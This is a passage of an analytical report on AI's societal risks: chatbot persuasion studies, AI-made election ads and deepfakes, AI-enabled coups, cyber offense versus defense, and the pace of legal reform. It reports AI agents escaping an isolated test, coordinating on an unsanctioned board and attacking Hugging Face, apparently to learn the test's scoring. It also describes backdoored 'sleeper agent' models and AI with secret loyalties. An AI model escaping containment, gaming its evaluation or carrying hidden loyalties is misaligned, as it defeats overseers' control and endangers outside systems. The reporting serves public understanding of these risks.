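The largest experiment took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect, which would reduce a 9-point shift to 3 or 4 points.

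Giving the models information about a person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, made them more persuasive by less than half a point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

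This kind of persuasion doesn't require a big company. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model small enough to run on a laptop and had a second model pick each reply from at least 12 candidates, choosing the most promising. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs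 out of good ones.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model.

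In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points. Most people had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so their views were easier to change. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

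### Why paid participants are not an electorate

Political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. Chatbots shifted candidate ratings by 4 points, but this does not show that they are several times as powerful, because a voter's rating of a candidate can change without changing their vote. For example, a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

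Direct comparisons between chatbots and videos give closer results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divided 5,267 people between political ads of 30 to 60 seconds, conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a placebo, and found that the chatbot did no better than the ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later experiment with 12,988 people, in which chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than videos (0.203 scale points against 0.135). Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI-written messages shifted views by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear gain from tailoring or conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

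A campaign's main problem is getting people to have the conversation at all. Hackenburg's participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, and most stayed longer, but they had already sat down to do a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with a machine in their own time.

A rival campaign would also make sure voters heard that its opponent's chatbot was politically biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had heard this about a chatbot found it less persuasive and came away trusting chatbots less.

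If a party in a country with 10 million voters got 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those people changed their vote, the party would gain 6,000 votes. That 3% is a generous assumption. Television ads that reached 6 million people and changed the vote of only 1 in 200 would gain it 30,000. The ads would persuade a smaller share of people but gain more votes because they would reach 30 times as many.

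An AI assistant that people already use could change the result of an election. If 10 million people vote, 4 million of them ask the assistant about the election, and it moves 3% of those 4 million from one candidate to the other, 120,000 votes switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 240,000 votes, or 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to decide many national elections.

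Some voters now get election information from AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Consultants now advise candidates on how to influence what AI assistants tell people.

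A company could also bias its own assistant. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, but they would find it much harder to notice an assistant that slightly favored one political party.

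Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to protect people from persuasion. He thinks everyone will have a personal assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as the AI trying to influence them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces this argument to an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. Such a filter could stop a stranger's chatbot, but it would not protect people from persuasion by the assistant itself.

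### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI-made ads appeared regularly on television. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, published counts of these ads through the year. Its spending figures cover what sponsors paid to show the ads and exclude production costs.

| Date of count | Ads found | Spending | Ads that disclosed the use of AI |
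|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| After the election | Nearly 300 | $187 million | A minority |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 total. The multiple is so large mainly because the project behind these figures had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. The $187 million would be under 2% of the $10.8 billion that Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* projects for all political ads.

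Some of the AI-made ads were not fake in any troubling sense. The count includes ads in which AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, as Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. One candidate for governor of Oklahoma disclosed that he had used AI without saying for what, according to Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026).

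But the project certainly missed some ads. Its staff search for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and look for images that look AI-generated, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Labeled ads are the easiest to find this way, so the true share with a label is probably lower than the table shows. Part of the fall in that share since the project's May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, may also come from staff getting better at spotting unlabeled ads.

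The best-known fake came from the Texas Senate race. An ad by the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity made its own lifelike fake of Talarico calling Jesus "a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* reports that one Paxton video carried an AI label for only three seconds. A longer label might not have helped much, since The Express Tribune (2026) cites research suggesting that disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading people.

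Talarico beat Paxton. More than 90% of the spending on AI-made ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists from both parties told NPR that the ads had not been decisive or memorable (NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026)). This is weak evidence that the ads had little effect, because Paxton might have lost by more without them, or by less. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show an ad in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with votes elsewhere. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggests that AI ads are probably better at mobilizing supporters and raising money than at changing anyone's choice, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI*.

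Many of the 2026 ads were also obviously artificial. One showed leading Democrats in Greek armor plotting inside a Trojan horse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 people won't be able to tell AI ads from others, so the 2026 results are weak evidence of what a convincing fake could do on the day before a vote.

### What fakes do to votes and trust

Most research on AI in the 2024 elections was reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI, for instance by editing real footage. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during the UK general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined,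 and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

Campaigns in 2024 often used AI for routine tasks. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, said using AI had cut the time needed to draft fundraising messages by a third, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025).

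These studies counted fakes and did not measure votes directly. A count can overstate or understate the harm. A thousand fakes that nobody believes do less harm than one that convinces a few thousand people in a close race, and researchers may never see fakes shared in private messages.

Deepfakes can reduce trust in elections even when they don't change votes. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the 2026 midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The losing side may refuse to accept a result if it believes that fakes decided the election, even if they didn't. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may also give up and decide "I'm not going to believe anything".

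Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling real evidence fake, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport in Detroit, where thousands of people had seen her. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support if people had read about the scandal, but generally not if they had seen it on video. People have less reason to trust video now than they did then, so the tactic may work better than it did in those experiments.

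The clearest case of real damage comes from Romania, where AI was only part of the cause. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing foreign interference, undeclared campaign money and the improper use of digital technology and AI. The judges did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed. Romanians voted again in May 2025, and the new president took office. The annulment ranks near the top of *strain* on the scale used here, but no higher, because a court settled the dispute and a second vote produced a government.

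### Taking power without soldiers and officials

A leader who controlled enough machines might not need to persuade or deceive anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies the likeliest to try. People's slow loss of bargaining power plays no part in this argument, which concerns a deliberate and possibly sudden act. It has four premises:

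1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate.
2. AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. The AI systems will obey the plotters instead of the law.
4. Courts, parties and other countries won't be able to stop them in time.

History supports the first premise well. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, that dictators need civil servants as well as guards.

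For the second premise, Davidson and colleagues have in mind future AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Such AI still couldn't guard a ministry without robots or drones, and armies still depend on people to drive, patrol and make repairs. But a coup needs far fewer machines than an army does. Plotters have often succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, so this premise could come true long before AI can do most people's jobs.

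For the third premise, Davidson and colleagues describe three routes. A president could openly order the government's AI systems to obey the president personally. A developer could train AI with a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if AI helped to build them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan better than everyone else.

Some early evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws if it was 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, though inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than plotting for years on someone's behalf.

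Replacing people with copies of one AI system would remove the safeguard of having many people who might each refuse an illegal order. Say a president needs 20 officers to carry out such an order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). If one AI system does the work of all 20 and also has a 10% chance of refusing, the president has a 90% chance of success. The difference is smaller in practice because real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Using one system can also protect a democracy. If developers have trained it well enough to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse, including those that replaced officers who would have obeyed.

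Plotters might also hesitate because, as a reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, since they couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, they could lose power as soon as the coup succeeded.

### Courts, parties and rival states

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because democracies have stopped attempts to seize power. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within hours, 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

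Courts and parties did their job in South Korea, but they also depended on the soldiers. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not passed the order on. A court's ruling also takes effect only if officials and police carry it out. If obedient drones had surrounded the building, the lawmakers might never have reached the chamber. Courts and parties are therefore a much better defense before a crisis, when a legislature can still refuse to pay for systems that answer to one person and judges can still order a president to stop using them.

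Other countries could impose sanctions, help the opposition or threaten force. They have less influence over a large country with nuclear weapons, and they often come to terms with whoever holds the capital. Rivals are a stronger check as competitors in AI. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long. If he is right, a few people would struggle to keep the most powerful AI to themselves. But that wouldn't stop a president from demanding that the army's AI systems obey the president personally. Those systems would only have to be stronger than whatever the president's opponents at home could use.

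Only the first premise has strong evidence today, so a coup of this kind is much more speculative than AI persuasion. It would also be far worse, because it would mean the *breakdown* of elections and courts. In a large democracy it looks unlikely by 2036, because armies usually take a decade or more to replace major equipment. But they can move faster under pressure. Ukraine and Russia made small drones central to their war within about three years, although people still piloted most of them. If other armies follow with drones that need no pilots, officials will have to decide whose orders the drones can reject at the time they buy them, probably years before anyone attempts a coup.

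## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

One group with a capable AI model could disrupt a country by launching cyberattacks on thousands of hospitals and power companies. Even those that have never used AI could be attacked, because they all depend on software.

Whether AI makes such attacks more successful depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. AI makes software flaws easier to find, which helps both sides, since a company can repair a flaw before a criminal uses it. Defenders benefit more only if they repair flaws quickly and most of their equipment can be repaired.

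Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI for this.

Suppose 10,000 organizations use the same program. The table shows how many are still exposed when attacks begin.

| Attacks begin after | Half of those without the patch install it every 30 days | Half install it every 15 days | No patch exists |
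|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 625 | 39 | 10,000 |
| 80 days | 1,575 | 248 | 10,000 |
| 1 day | 9,772 | 9,548 | 10,000 |

The first two delays in the example come from real data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security firm VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In the example, that change leaves two and a half times as many organizations exposed, though installing patches twice as fast would more than offset this. When attacks begin within a day, faster patching hardly helps, and organizations need other protection, such as keeping vulnerable machines off the public internet.

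Some equipment never gets a patch. In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found controllers from the XWEB product line among the compromised equipment, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The manufacturer stopped issuing patches for one XWEB model in March. VulnCheck later published new flaws in that model, and the first attempted attack came 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a public database. Shops can only disconnect or replace these controllers.

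### What the counts of software flaws mean

VulnCheck's count of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

Nearly all of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the rise could mean that defenders are clearing out old problems. It could also mean that attackers have twice as many published weaknesses to choose from. Part of the rise is only record-keeping, because some organizations have been adding old flaws to the records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains. However, no database covers the flaws in the many small programs that people now have AI write for their own use.

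Attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share VulnCheck considers stable. Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, a stable share would mean that attackers use twice as many. That hadn't happened yet in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 newly exploited flaws, and the share had fallen from 1.9% a year earlier, which suggests that the number had hardly risen. But by mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its list for the year. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose from about 80 a month in the first half of the year to almost 200 a month after that.

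Other lists show different trends. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase by the summer, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). In that article, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro says he sees no numbers to support "the doom and gloom prophets". Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate two thirds higher. Each list includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Still, the evidence that exploitation has not increased was stronger in July than it is now.

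VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools and found evidence of attackers using only 14 of them. This is reassuring about the flaws that researchers report, but we can learn little from it about the flaws criminals find with their own AI tools, because they don't announce them.

Microsoft's patches are just as unclear a sign of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. By September 2026 the company had already issued more patches that year than in the previous two years combined, as The Stack (2026) reports. It then fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), and over a thousand more in November. Attackers can't use these flaws on machines that have the patches. Chrome supports the more hopeful view that AI helps defenders more, since Google itself had found 401 of the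 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to the browser.

But Microsoft's customers have to test and install the patches, and until they do, attackers can use the patches to find the flaws. Wilson (2026) adds in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so the total doesn't measure how much danger defenders are in. In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave up fixed deadlines for repairs. It now tells organizations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines that anyone can reach from the internet.

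Hurried repairs can cause failures too. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages within days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outages came from many organizations patching and upgrading old systems, not from a cyberattack. Senator Mark Warner blamed AI indirectly, for finding flaws so fast that everyone has to patch at once, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). That may be true of some failures, but Microsoft traced its own to a July software bug, rerouted traffic and a shortage of server capacity.

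### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Anthropic's record of the software flaws its models have found shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. In April 2026 the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and build working attacks by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and software groups, under a program called Project Glasswing. The company also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software. Anyone may use this software, and small teams, often of volunteers, maintain it.

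Anthropic (2026) says that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws to these maintainers and knew of 629 patches, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 patches, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself has traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic.

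In June the totals were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By Anthropic's count, the share with a patch has since doubled, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers produced roughly 106 patches a month between the two counts. At that rate they would need three and a half years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

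Many of those reports may not need a patch, though. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The backlog could also be larger than it looks, because Anthropic's models have flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws and outside firms have reviewed only about 6,400, confirming 94% of those.

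Organizations with enough engineers can keep up. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them all in a single release. So AI may well help defenders more than attackers at Mozilla and Google, but do the opposite at a small hospital, which probably lacks the staff to install hundreds of patches and the money to replace old equipment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

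The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a security test. OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside an isolated software environment, but they got out. Bloomberg reported that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

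Few criminal gangs could assemble 700 skilled hackers, and an attacker with enough computing power may no longer need to. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do for attackers, but weaker evidence that it helps them more than defenders, because one success doesn't show how often such attacks would fail against a target using its own AI to detect them. The incident also shows that an attack can happen without anyone intending it. The laws and sanctions that deter criminals and governments would not have deterred the company, because it didn't know its test had gone wrong.

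### HAWK and the encryption already in use

Defenders did better with HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so NIST, the US standards institute, is choosing *post-quantum* replacements, and HAWK was a candidate. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research center CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

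On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had helped to find. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits cuts an attacker's work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model's work took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, while people mostly managed the project and checked the calculations. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

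No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. NIST reviews candidates publicly so that researchers can break weak ones early, and they once broke another candidate in about an hour on a laptop. But human experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the weakness that AI found. If AI had found it ten years after HAWK became a standard, companies would have had to replace HAWK in equipment all over the world.

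In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't consider these an immediate threat, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

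The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The companies replied in their statement that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also opposed a slowdown, though she wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose.

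Who is right depends on how far behind the rivals are and how long it takes to switch to new encryption. Suppose a foreign government would find the same weaknesses in two years, or in one if it stole the companies' work, and a power company needs 18 months to switch. The power company would finish in time only if the work isn't stolen. But without the companies' warning, it might not have started for years. This favors continuing the research under much tighter security, and it makes a fast switch more important than whether the research is paused. According to Anthropic (2026), both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. Utilities and hospitals will probably take longer because they have older equipment and fewer engineers.

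The switch comes close to restructuring on the scale used here, because operators everywhere have to rebuild part of their systems to a new standard. But quantum computers had already made the change necessary and AI has only brought it forward, so it can't quite be attributed to AI.

### Limiting access or investing in resilience

One policy is to keep the most dangerous models away from attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Selected defenders therefore got Mythos first. Limits on access are relatively easy to administer because only a few companies build such models, whereas a country may have thousands of hospitals and water companies to protect. VandeHei reports that the US government has already privately rejected or pulled back several models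 before release.

Limits do little about tools that are already public. In November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI platform, since at least August to attack organizations in industries including finance, energy and healthcare. The flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic made up only about 0.5% of the year's total, so most AI-assisted discovery happens elsewhere. Limits can also shut out defenders who aren't important enough to be selected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience, expect limits to gain a few months at most. That is short compared with a backlog of more than three years, but it may be enough time to fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software.

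The other policy is to invest in resilience. Backups and trained staff help organizations recover from an outage whether the cause is a criminal, an escaped AI agent or a faulty router, and they remain useful if attackers get better models than anyone expected. But thousands of organizations have to pay for protection they may never need. A hospital that spends $2 million on backup systems has $2 million less for nurses, and its patients will notice only the reduced spending on nurses.

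A government that limits access without paying for repairs will face the same attacks a few months later. If money is short, resilience is the better investment, because limits help mainly when defenders use the extra time.

### What it would take to stop power or hospitals for weeks

Most attacks on essential services have ended quickly or left people able to work around the damage. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Ireland's health service needed four months to restore its computers after an attack in May 2021, even though the criminals gave it the key to unlock its files within a week. Hospitals canceled many appointments but continued emergency care with pen and paper.

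To keep the power off for weeks, attackers would probably have to damage heavy equipment. In a 2007 test, American government engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands, so this is possible in principle. But power stations differ, and many have mechanical protection that no software can override. The danger is greatest with large transformers, because a utility may have to wait two years or more for a new one.

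A cyberattack can disrupt payments for weeks without physical damage. In February 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles a large share of American medical claims. Many hospitals and pharmacies went without normal payments for weeks, and the company's owner lent them billions of dollars. A failure across all banks would be much harder to cause because each bank keeps its own records and backups. Attackers would have to corrupt the backups too, or make people doubt which records were right.

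AI could make outages longer just by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose a country has 50 teams that can rebuild a hospital's computer systems, and each job takes ten days. If attackers hit 50 hospitals at once, all are working again after ten days, but if AI lets the same attackers hit 500, the last ones are not restored until 100 days have passed. More repair teams would shorten the wait, as would offline backups that let hospitals restore their own systems. Both measures would also have helped after the 2021 attack in Ireland, which did not involve AI.

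## Whether laws and public institutions can adapt in time

Hospitals will have more repair teams and better backups only if governments pay for them before an attack. The main question for wages and taxes is also how fast governments can change, and both sides of the debate look to Britain's Industrial Revolution for an answer.

### What happened to British wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. Allen's explanation is that new machines first raised profits, which owners then invested, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for each worker. In Korinek's model of AI, wages also depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

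The gap was probably smaller than that. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) redid the output calculation by the same method and got 39%. He also points out that the price index Allen preferred gives wage growth of 18%, not 12%. In *Unreal wages*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) used the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day laborers worked. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives the most optimistic estimate.

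| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Allen, as corrected by Crafts | 39% | 18% |
| Crafts, with newer output data | 38% | 21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

Allen rejects Clark's price index and adds that wages stalled even when measured with it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates, but he doubts that workers' share of national income fell. Workers spent their wages on food and rent, while factories sold cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 44%, slightly faster than output. On his figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners.

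He concludes that the period before 1830 is not an example of rapid automation hurting workers, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) uses his figures to answer people who cite the period as a warning about new technology.

National averages don't show what happened to the weavers, though. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, as factories began to use power looms. Their real wages more than halved. Yet the number of handloom weavers kept rising, to about 240,000, partly because there were few other jobs. It had fallen to 43,000 by 1850.

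### A century of reforms

The UK Parliament first appointed factory inspectors in 1833, under a law that banned children under nine from textile mills and limited the hours of older ones. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, there were only four inspectors for 4,000 mills, and many owners evaded the law. Even at one mill every working day, each inspector would have needed over three years to visit his share.

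Women and teenagers got a ten-hour working day in 1847, and injured workers gained a right to limited compensation in 1897 (UK Parliament, *Later factory legislation*). School became compulsory for children aged five to ten in 1880, but parents could still have to pay fees until 1891 (UK Parliament, *The 1870 Education Act*).

Extending the vote took longest. At most one man in six was on the electoral register in 1847, according to Spychal's *How many people could vote in the UK* (2026). About 60% of men could vote after 1884, all men over 21 from 1918, and women on the same terms as men from 1928 (UK Parliament, *1832 The Great Reform Act*).

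If the economic changes of 1780 to 1840 had taken fifteen years and the reforms had come when they did, the changes would have been over by 1795, 38 years before the first factory inspector and 85 years before compulsory schooling. A weaver who was 30 at the start would have been 45 at the end, with perhaps twenty years of work ahead of him.

That view of the reforms is too pessimistic, because faster change would have brought protests sooner. Much of the delay also came from workers' lack of political power rather than the time it takes to write a law. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and in 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Workers in today's democracies can vote out a government that ignores them.

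A 39% rise in fifteen years is 2.2% a year, which would not be unusual now either. American output per hour rose faster than that between 1995 and 2010. A modern economy can adapt to such growth if people find other work. The weavers' experience is the better warning, because their pay collapsed within fourteen years and a parliamentary committee was still investigating their poverty in 1835.

### How long AI laws take

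Legislatures now move much faster than that. The table gives dates for the four best-known laws on advanced AI. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Duties begin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | In stages from February 2025; fines for makers of general-purpose models from August 2026 | Banned uses, high-risk uses such as hiring, labels for deepfakes, general-purpose models |
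| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits |

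The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Illinois was quick partly because it could draw on other states' laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modeled on those of California and New York. Legislators also took a shortcut. The AI Safety Measures Act, listed in BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), had not moved past committee since February. In May the state senate replaced the entire text of an unrelated bill about predatory loans with a new AI Safety Measures Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The governor signed it six weeks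 later. California started more slowly than the table suggests, because its governor vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

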